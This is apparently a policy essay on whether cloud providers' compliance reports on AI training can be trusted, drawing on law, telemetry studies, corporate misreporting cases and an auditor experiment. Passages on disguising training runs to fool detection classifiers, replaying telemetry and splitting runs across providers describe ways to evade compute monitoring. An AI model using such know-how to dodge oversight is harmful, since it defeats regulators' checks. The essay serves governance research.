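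American law also gives companies that cooperate some protection. A 1977 provision of securities law excuses public companies from the usual duty to keep accurate financial records if they act on a written national security directive from the head of a federal agency with presidential authority. The provision shows that Congress has allowed national security to override an important rule about accurate records, though it doesn't authorize an agency to compel a false report to Brazil. In 2008 Congress gave legal immunity to telecom companies that had helped with surveillance after the September 11 attacks.

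Even if Brazil discovered a false report and sued in an American court, the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of a case. Lying in the report would still be illegal, but the privilege can make it very hard to punish because the court may dismiss the case. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit on this ground against a Boeing subsidiary that the plaintiffs said had helped the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured.

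### Leaving something out

A cloud company with a secret customer would probably prefer to omit the customer rather than lie. Whether the omission makes the report false depends on what else the report claims. Suppose the company ran 40 large jobs in Johor and may describe only 39 of them:

| Wording of the report | True if it omits the secret job? | What Brazil could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran these 39 large jobs." | Yes, literally | Nothing about a missing job |
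| "These 39 are all the large jobs we ran." | No | Nothing, unless it catches the lie or the company refuses to sign |
| "These are all the large jobs that we may lawfully describe." | Yes | That there may be others |
| "These 39 jobs used 94 percent of the computing time we sold." | Yes | That the other 6 percent needs an explanation |

Brazil should therefore insist on either a claim of completeness or a total that it can compare with the list. The first wording lets the company mislead Brazil without writing a false sentence. An honest company under a secrecy order has to refuse to sign the second, and Brazil can learn from the refusal. The US government might forbid the fourth wording if the total revealed something about a classified program, but the missing total would also be a warning.

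American securities law makes a similar distinction. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders can use the main rule against misleading statements to sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. Brazil couldn't rely on that rule unless it had bought the company's shares, but it could write the same distinction into an agreement and treat a misleading omission as a breach.

The CLOUD Act barely affects whether any of these sentences is true. A government worried about whether AI reports are true should ask about classified contracts and informal requests instead.

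### What a treaty or a published opinion could change

In an AI agreement, the United States could promise not to use a nondisclosure order, a classified contract or an export license to keep a covered workload out of a report. Congress would probably have to change the relevant statutes, because American courts don't automatically enforce a treaty as domestic law. Congress could later repeal those changes, but other governments would see it do so.

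Under the CLOUD Act, a provider may tell a qualifying foreign government that investigators have demanded content belonging to one of its citizens or residents, even if the provider is under a nondisclosure order. Only Britain and Australia currently benefit from this exception. It is a small precedent, but an AI agreement could extend it to demands that affect a compliance report.

The Justice Department could act sooner. Its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch normally follows, could publish one stating that no existing law lets officials require a company to give a foreign government a false or misleadingly incomplete report. The president could also publicly order agencies not to ask for such a report. Britain would probably find these steps fairly reassuring, and Brazil might too. China would point out that a president can secretly withdraw such an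 order, and that American critics gave little weight to the legal opinion Huawei obtained about Chinese law.

Informal cooperation is harder to rule out, since no statute has to authorize it. Congress could make it a crime to knowingly give a treaty partner a false compliance report, even at an agency's request. Malaysia could pass a similar law for data centers on its territory without waiting for Congress, and could apply it to the local manager who signs the report. But a manager in Johor can vouch only for what headquarters has disclosed, so the law would also have to require access to the records behind the report.

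## How much a cloud company knows about what its customers run

The records behind a report on Johor would show how many chips each customer rented and how heavily it used them, but probably not what it was building. So even an honest company under no government pressure might not know whether prohibited training took place there.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made the original case that cloud companies know enough to help enforce AI rules. They interviewed six commercial providers and studied several companies' privacy policies. They concluded that providers can probably work out what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it uses, mostly from information they already have. This information is metadata, which describes a job without revealing its contents.

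| What a provider can see | What it helps to show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Use a false or borrowed identity |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all, since the bill depends on it |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | Reshape the job, probably making it slower |
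| How busy each chip and its memory are (only some providers collect this) | The type of job and the computing actually done | Reshape the job, probably making it slower |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the job is for | No need to, since providers normally don't look |

### Telling training from inference

In each training step, a model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the chips calculate how to improve them (the backward pass) and then update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference needs only the forward pass.

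A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. The chips go through each step together and constantly exchange results, but send little data to the internet. Inference servers answer requests from outside, so their load rises and falls with demand. Power use also differs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training servers reached peak power use together, so operators had only about 3 percent headroom for adding servers to the same power supply, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

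Heim and colleagues cited a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, where hardware and software vary more. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Later experiments have done better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training.

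Even that error rate could be a problem for a provider with many customers. If 1,000 large jobs include ten training runs, the classifier should catch nearly all ten but also flag about 30 other jobs, so about three out of four flags would be false. Checking each job repeatedly over several weeks would remove many random errors, but an unusual inference service might look like training every time.

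Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier in response. The classifier was right about 95 percent of the time on average against most kinds of disguise it hadn't seen before. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the attacker had studied its inner workings. The hardest disguise to catch mixed a little training into a lot of inference and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights.

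Rahman and Tajdari detected training on several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time. It was easier to catch than training on one chip, partly because multiple chips have to exchange data. A run on 10,000 chips should therefore be harder to hide, though their experiments used at most eight at a time.

The readings are useful only if the customer can't forge them. Customers who rent whole servers often control the operating system, so a provider might have to rely on its own power and network equipment. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Using five-second recordings of power alone, they told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97 percent accuracy.

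They also tried four disguises. Their improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it hadn't seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth, LoRA, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that rate to at least 98 percent.

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If the same penalties applied to a large cluster, disguising a 60-day run would lengthen it to between 83 and 195 days. A customer racing other laboratories might not accept that delay, but a government with a secret program might.

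*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data center by looking for the regular rhythm of training steps in its power use. The power traces come from a mathematical model, so they don't show how well the method would work at a real data center in Johor.

Training may also become harder to recognize, even when customers aren't hiding it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then adjusts its weights toward the better ones, so the chips can spend most of their time on work that looks like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power at inference.

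### What a provider can learn from the total

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips in Johor for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and on average the customer uses 40 percent of that. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (5.2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is twice the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

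The provider can estimate the total number of operations without opening any of the customer's files. The bill lists the number of chips and the hours, which put the maximum at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. To find the actual figure, the provider has to measure or guess how busy the chips were. It also needs to know the type of arithmetic, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

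But the customer might have used all this computing to train one model, or ten models with a tenth each, all below the EU threshold. If the ten ran side by side, traffic records would probably show ten groups of chips that exchanged little data with each other. Ten runs in a row on all the chips would be harder to distinguish from a single run with pauses.

Even if the provider knew there had been only one run, it couldn't work out from the total which model the customer had trained. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. By that rule, 2 × 10²⁵ operations could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 33 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion weights on about 8 trillion. The total could also be the same for a customer service chatbot and a tool for designing pathogens, because it doesn't depend on whether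 the tokens come from novels, computer code or virus genomes. Nor would it include any training done before the model came to Johor.

How much a cloud provider can help enforce an agreement therefore depends on what the agreement prohibits. The provider could do a lot to enforce a ban on unannounced training runs above 10²⁵ operations. But to enforce a ban on training with dangerous biological data, it would have to read the customer's files or have the customer prove what was in them.

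In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. Lu points out that the draft rule didn't explain who would judge those capabilities, or how.

### What keeps a provider from seeing more

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the service running or obey the law. Privacy law adds further limits when the files contain personal data. Lu argues that the US Fourth Amendment may protect encrypted files better than usage figures, so a rule that requires only chip-hour figures would be easier to defend in court. Customers can also use confidential computing to keep even the provider's engineers from seeing their code and data.

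A company that leases out a whole building may know even less, because the tenant installs its own servers. The landlord would mainly see how much electricity the tenant uses. A steady load of about 13 megawatts could come from 10,000 H100s or from plenty of other equipment. Sometimes several companies each know part of what happens at a site. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center and Oracle provides the computing. An honest report from Crusoe alone would contain little information about OpenAI's models.

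A shell company can pass a basic know-your-customer check with genuine registration papers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a firm's real owners. Providers could afford this because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A government could probably still hide its ownership of a firm.

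Customers can also split a training run across providers to keep each provider's count below a threshold. If the customer in the example spent 15 days with each of four providers, each would count only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking computing speed as well as total operations. Each provider would see 10,000 chips working fast enough to pass 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, which should prompt questions.

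The customer could instead rent 2,500 chips from each of the four providers for the full 60 days. At that speed, the customer would need 116 days to pass the threshold at any one provider. Training across four sites is harder, but none of the providers would see anything very unusual. To detect the training run, someone would have to combine their reports and recognize the customer, who might have used four different names.

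### When the provider is the AI developer

The provider may also be reporting on its own work. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, and Amazon and Microsoft develop models too. Other AI developers have close ties to a provider. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave the examples of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A provider that builds a cluster for a partner probably knows that the partner plans to train a model there, even if the provider's billing records don't show it.

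A cloud company that trains its own model knows the code, the data and the purpose, so it can't claim ignorance. But a false report about that work is also less likely to conflict with anyone else's records. If Microsoft misreported an ordinary customer's work, the customer's bills, files and employees could contradict it, whereas Google would hold all the evidence about its own work.

Heim and colleagues warn that an AI company might avoid the rules by calling its work internal use or by not listing itself as a customer. Brazil should therefore ask for reports on the company's own computing jobs in the same form as reports on other customers' jobs.

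The classifiers wouldn't protect Brazil from a dishonest provider. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a company operating its own hardware controls all the software, so it could send a regulator false readings unless the chips were built to prevent that. Gargiulo and Kulp add that the company could replay readings from a permitted job while it ran a forbidden one.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests about the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a review. Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what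 the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On August 6, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Their sources included leaked Microsoft documents and 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit's commander met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit set up a separate area within Azure.

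The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said it had never known that the unit was using its services to surveil civilians. One intelligence source thought Microsoft's managers in Israel could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

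According to Arab News' *Unit 8200 uses Azure cloud service to store millions of phone calls*, the Guardian also reported that the May finding had relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States had begun to doubt what those staff had told them. On August 15, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

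The company reversed itself on September 25. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the new review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had shut off some of those services. It had examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

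In May, Microsoft cleared the ministry of breaking its terms of service, but in September it cut off services to enforce those terms. The September findings didn't directly contradict everything Microsoft had said in May, since they didn't show that anyone had used Azure to target people in Gaza.

A provider with good metadata can still miss a violation if nobody checks for it. Microsoft changed its mind without gaining any new access to the customer's data. Its billing system had presumably recorded the storage in the Netherlands all along, but by September journalists had told the company what to look for, and it may have been relying less on its Israeli staff.

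The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft issued a final update in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's findings were unchanged and that neither Covington nor its technical consultants had ever looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it had already given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. None of the five sets of changes it listed would let it see more of what a customer runs.

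Microsoft is reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. This applies directly to compliance reports because an employee with such a clearance might know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters, which could then sign a false report in good faith.

Cutting off the services may not have ended the surveillance. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* cites the Guardian's sources, who said that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August story and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also dismissed the head of its Israeli branch over the affair, according to press reports cited in The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch*.

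In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft's Irish business had helped to process illegal surveillance data, and submitted internal Microsoft files with the complaint. Microsoft disputed the council's criticism of the company's inquiries (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, 2025). The regulator said it was assessing the complaint (Al-Monitor, *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025).

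Microsoft would probably have found a large training run easier to detect than stored phone calls, because 10,000 chips training one model follow a recognizable pattern, while stored calls look much like any other stored files. But Microsoft would have had just as much trouble finding out what the model was for.

### What an honest company could sign

The statement that no prohibited training took place in Johor combines claims about customers, workloads, completeness and government interference. On its own knowledge, an honest provider could sign something narrower:

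- It checked who owned its large customers and found no hidden owner. It couldn't promise that none existed.
- It can say how many operations each customer used, within a stated margin, and which jobs looked like large training runs. It can't say what its customers' models were for.
- The list covers every chip that it operates at the site, including those it used itself. It can't cover servers that a tenant installed in a leased building, or the rest of a job that a customer split across providers.
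- Nobody asked the people who prepared the report to change it or leave anything out. They can't speak for colleagues with secret clearances.

The claim about training runs most needs testing, because the published experiments on real chips were small. An independent team could run a blind trial in a working data center. It would rent 1,000 chips for a day at a time, under several company names, and run a random mix of open training, disguised training, reinforcement learning, inference and scientific computing. The provider's staff would agree to the trial in advance but wouldn't know which customers were part of it. They would write their report from the metadata they normally collect.

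If the provider caught all 59 disguised training runs, the team could be about 95 percent confident that the provider would miss fewer than 5 percent of runs disguised in those ways, because 0.95⁵⁹ is a little under 0.05. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 59 runs would cost about $3.5 million, a small sum for governments negotiating an AI agreement. The team could use the inference and scientific jobs to measure how often the provider accused innocent customers.

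The trial could also compare two ways of detecting violations. Most classifiers learn from examples of training runs, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that learns only what a customer's declared job looks like and flags anything different. This could catch disguises that nobody had predicted, but it might also flag honest customers whenever they update their software.

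Some of the trial's training runs should use the same code with different data, such as ordinary text in one run and harmless genetic sequences in another. If the provider could tell these apart better than chance, its metadata would reveal more about a model's purpose than Heim and colleagues expected. The team should also split a few runs between two providers, to test whether someone who combined the two providers' reports would notice the split.

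## Whether commercial interest rewards accurate reports

A provider that did well in such a trial would know which tenants in Johor had probably trained large models, but it would still have to decide whether to tell Brazil. The companies argue that lying would be foolish because foreign customers would leave if they found out. Skeptics argue that a company with a lot of foreign revenue will be tempted to report that all is well, because it could lose much of that revenue by admitting that someone broke the rules in one of its data centers.

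### When accuracy pays

Suppose a prohibited training run has taken place in Johor and the company knows about it. Let *G* be the business it would keep by hiding the run, *p* the chance that someone exposes the false report, and *L* the loss if that happens. On money alone, accuracy pays when

$$p \times L > G$$

Suppose admitting the run would cost the company $100 million in canceled contracts, and getting caught in a lie would cost it $1 billion. The company does better by telling the truth only if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent.

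If an admission would lose the company a share *a* of its foreign revenue, and an exposed lie would lose it a larger share *b*, accuracy is more profitable when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Foreign revenue is on both sides of this inequality and cancels out, so a company with $50 billion in foreign sales has the same incentive as one with $5 billion. The size of the foreign business therefore doesn't support either side's argument. The incentive depends on the chance of exposure and on how much more harshly customers treat a lie than an honest admission. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, a lie would have to lose the company more than ten times as much revenue as an admission for accuracy to be more profitable.

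Brazil can do little to raise the chance that a false report is exposed. Customers sometimes notice when a provider mishandles their files, but Brazil has no files in Johor. The tenant that trained the model wouldn't tell, so exposure would have to come from the company's employees, reporters or foreign intelligence agencies.

The company depends on Washington for export licenses and federal contracts, which can give it a reason to report accurately or to lie. If Washington wants the truth, the company risks losing them by lying, as well as facing penalties for false statements to BIS. But honesty carries the same risk to its licenses and contracts if Washington wants the run kept secret.

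Customers who can't easily leave will punish a company less, whether it admits a problem or lies about it. This probably favors lying, because a clean report wins customers early, and if the lie is exposed, they have already moved to the company's service. The US government has itself been a customer in this position. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, spent most of five years reviewing GCC High, Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica reports that the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft never provided them in the detail the reviewers wanted.

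In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, largely because several agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Even if Microsoft is right, the US government approved a product that its own experts couldn't fully assess, and it has far more leverage than Malaysia's government.

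Private customers describe a similar problem. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which US technology leaders said they stayed with Azure mainly to avoid extra fees. They also wanted regulators to step in, so they weren't neutral.

### How far a clean report should move a reader

Suppose Brazilian officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the company is complying, and that a compliant company always sends a clean report while a violator sends one 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 such companies, 80 comply and send clean reports, and 18 of the 20 violators send them too. So 80 of the 98 clean reports are true, and a clean report should raise the officials' confidence only from 80 percent to about 82 percent.

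Now suppose that outside checks cut the violators' rate to 10 percent. Only two violators send clean reports, so a clean report is true in 80 cases out of 82, or about 98 percent. The general formula, with *c* for the reader's starting belief and *v* for the share of violators who report "compliant", is

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,v}$$

All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The same arithmetic works for more suspicious readers:

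| Belief in compliance before the report | After a clean report, if 90% of violators send one | After a clean report, if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 53% | 91% |
| 20% | 22% | 71% |

A Chinese analyst whose starting belief was 20 percent would learn almost nothing from an unchecked report, but would have good reason to change their mind after a well-checked one. The result depends heavily on how violators behave, and less on the starting belief than one might expect.

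Whether a company admits a violation depends partly on its commercial incentives. When the expected loss from exposure is smaller than the gain from hiding a violation, most violators will report that they complied. Better checking catches some of these false reports and deters others. It may also increase the share of companies that comply in the first place, because a company that expects to have to admit a violation has more reason to prevent it.

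### Microsoft's account of the Storm-0558 hack

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a Microsoft signing key that let it forge the digital passes the email service accepts as proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) compares what Microsoft told the public with what it knew.

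Customers needed to know how the hackers had obtained the key. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft said publicly that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory. It said staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could probably reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Soon after publishing the post, it realized that it had no evidence for that part of its account, and it admitted the error to the board in November 2023. But it didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, more than six months after publishing it, and only after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause couldn't judge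 the remaining danger.

The board didn't accuse Microsoft of inventing the theory, and it thanked the company for its full cooperation. So Microsoft was fairly candid with investigators in private while it left a known error in what it told customers. Brazil would rely on the kind of statement that customers saw.

The episode also shows how much the chance of exposure depends on access to records. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, which it could do because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The British victims didn't have those logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft first told the center about three affected accounts, then found more victims. Britain is a close American ally and was checking Microsoft's account of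 a hack on British organizations. Brazil would have even more trouble checking claims about a stranger's workload in Johor.

The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, so a company that made a similar mistake today might face fewer persistent questions.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon about its engineers

Microsoft used engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain Pentagon systems for about nine years before ProPublica exposed the practice in July 2025. Microsoft said that it had described the escort arrangement in its security documents and that the government had approved it.

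ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted on February 28, 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, Microsoft explained that when "non-screened personnel" needed access, a screened operator would escort them. Microsoft didn't mention that the unscreened people could be foreigners, that some worked in China, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The Pentagon's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan.

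Everything Microsoft wrote about escorts in that passage may have been true. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A list of 39 large jobs would mislead Brazil in the same way if it left out a fortieth. Microsoft didn't comment on the omissions, but defended the escorted sessions as "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations".

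Microsoft's commercial motive for using escorts is unusually well documented. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Pentagon officials had suggested Microsoft hire US citizens to do the maintenance. Indy Crowley, the manager who handled the talks, said this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that escorts let Microsoft "go to market faster", though he also thought the controls left little risk. A former employee who had opposed the idea recalled, "People who got in the way of scaling up did not stay." The company's incentives can therefore differ from its employees', because a false or incomplete report might hurt Microsoft years later, while a manager who objects to it may suffer immediately.

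One escort said they had warned Microsoft about the practice over several years and that it had thanked them each time. Tom Schiller, a former contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. An inspector general's office interviewed him under oath, decided the matter was for management to handle, and closed the case. The practice ended only after reporters wrote about it.

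Microsoft had used similar arrangements at the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. It acknowledged that its written plan for the Justice Department didn't mention foreign engineers either, but said it had told officials there about them before 2020.

According to ProPublica, the Pentagon called the practice a "breach of trust" in a letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. It then required escorts to be technically qualified. In December 2025, Trump signed a law against using engineers in China and other adversarial countries for this work (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). These steps should prevent a repeat, but a letter and an audit are mild punishment for a company whose federal cloud business is worth billions of dollars. The loss term in the model may therefore be quite small, even when the misled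 customer is the US military.

### Google, Oracle and Amazon

Google made a false statement to several governments in 2010 and corrected it quickly. Its Street View cars, which photographed streets for its maps, also recorded details of nearby wireless networks. On April 27 Google told European data protection authorities that the cars didn't collect payload data, the information people sent over those networks. Hamburg's regulator then asked to audit the cars' data. Google's *WiFi data collection* (2010), a blog post of May 14, acknowledges that the earlier statement was wrong and that the company checked again because of the regulator's request.

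Google corrected itself in 17 days, while Microsoft took six months. Google may have been more conscientious, but a regulator was also about to look at the evidence. The US Federal Communications Commission later found that the engineer who wrote the code had told colleagues, including a senior manager, about the payload data. Whoever drafted the April statement may not have known this, so the statement could have been sincere but false.

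Hamburg eventually fined Google €145,000, close to the legal maximum of €150,000. The fine was less than a millionth of Google's stock market value, based on figures in IT Pro's *Hamburg fines Google for Street View data breach*. The regulator called such sanctions "totally inadequate". So the request for an audit probably did more than the threat of punishment to get an accurate statement.

Oracle relied on a narrow definition of Oracle Cloud when it categorically denied a breach in March 2025, after a hacker offered to sell millions of records from its cloud servers. It then began telling customers privately that someone had broken into other systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*. In written notices on April 7, Oracle repeated that its current cloud service was untouched, but admitted that the hacker had taken user names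 from "two obsolete servers". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought these might belong to an older product, Oracle Classic, which would make the denial literally true.

Oracle's description of the stolen data also looks incomplete. heise online's *Oracle intrusion* reports that the attacker's sample files also contained email addresses, scrambled passwords and timestamps as recent as March 2025. In its alert of April 16, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) cited public reporting and called the scope and impact unconfirmed. If Oracle reported on its "AI cloud" in Johor, Brazil would need to know whether that name covered every server in the building.

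The best-known dispute about Amazon's candor concerns its online store rather than its cloud business. In 2019, an Amazon lawyer told a congressional committee that the company didn't use individual sellers' data to develop its own products. The Wall Street Journal reported the next year that some employees had used that data. In 2022, members of the committee asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed Congress, and Amazon denied misleading anyone. Amazon, Google and Oracle told ProPublica that they didn't use staff in China to support US government systems. These are also the companies' own statements, so they can't show that the three report more accurately than Microsoft.

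### Reports against a company's own interest

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In January 2024, while the Storm-0558 review was under way, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read some of its corporate email. A new US securities rule required prompt disclosure of serious incidents, but Microsoft said this one hadn't materially affected its operations, so it may have disclosed more than the rule required. Two months later, it added that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code.

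In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results even if that meant giving up its business in the country. The same campaign had targeted more than two dozen companies, but only a handful of the others said so publicly. The rest weren't necessarily lying, since most had no duty to disclose the attacks, but their silence suggests that Google's candor was unusual.

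Accenture, a consultancy that also sells a cloud platform to the US government, says it alerted the government to possible misstatements about the platform's security. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee, who has pleaded not guilty. A company that reports a problem early can present it as one person's misconduct, so reporting this one may have served Accenture's commercial interest. Microsoft's reversal over Unit 8200 is weaker evidence of candor, because the Guardian had already published the story.

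Most of the failures were omissions, narrow wording or slow corrections, and there is no proof that any of the cloud companies made up a set of records. That is mildly reassuring about fabricated figures but less so about completeness, which Brazil would find hardest to check. Several of the failures also misled the US government, even though it had contracts, inspectors and a right to see the documents.

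These cases can't show how often the companies misreport, because reporters cover known failures, not accurate filings or undiscovered lies. Microsoft appears so often partly because reporters have investigated it. ProPublica's *Zero Trust*, a series on the company's security, has published 18 stories since 2024.

### Data that would give a rate

Inspectors could start by picking 300 of the reports that BIS receives under its November rule at random and checking them on site. If they found no false ones, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such reports were false, by the same arithmetic as in the blind trial.

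A clean report can be uninformative even when very few reports are false. Suppose two companies in 100 break the rules and all 100 report "compliant". Only 2 percent of the reports are false, but every violator has lied, so Brazil learns nothing from a clean report. Brazil needs to know what share of violators send clean reports, which was 90 percent or 10 percent in the earlier example.

To estimate how often violators file clean reports, researchers would have to start by collecting every breach of a reporting rule that a regulator or court had established from evidence other than the company's own report. They could then look up what each company had filed before anyone caught it. If 45 out of 50 violators had filed clean reports, the estimate would be 90 percent. The true share would probably be higher, because companies that hide violations well are less likely to be in the sample.

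Researchers could also estimate how many violations nobody has found, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose reporters had uncovered 12 violations and inspectors 10, with 4 on both lists. If the two groups worked independently, the total would be about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

The two lists contain 18 different violations, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. But inspectors often follow up news stories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

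BIS is best placed to do this work for AI chips because it holds the companies' filings and investigates violations. It could publish the totals without releasing any company's confidential filing, although Beijing would want someone else to check the count.

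## What an auditor outside US control would need

An outside auditor could do that counting and check the companies' reports directly. But the cloud companies already have outside auditors, whom they choose and pay. A government that doubts Microsoft's word has some reason to doubt a firm that Microsoft can replace. Researchers can't easily measure how much this matters, because they have to find out what an auditor may have hidden. Four economists measured it at factories in western India.

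### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant picks and pays the auditor. The rules looked strict because the regulator could ban auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

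In practice, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. They worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

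- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

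Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator punished large violations most harshly. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants.

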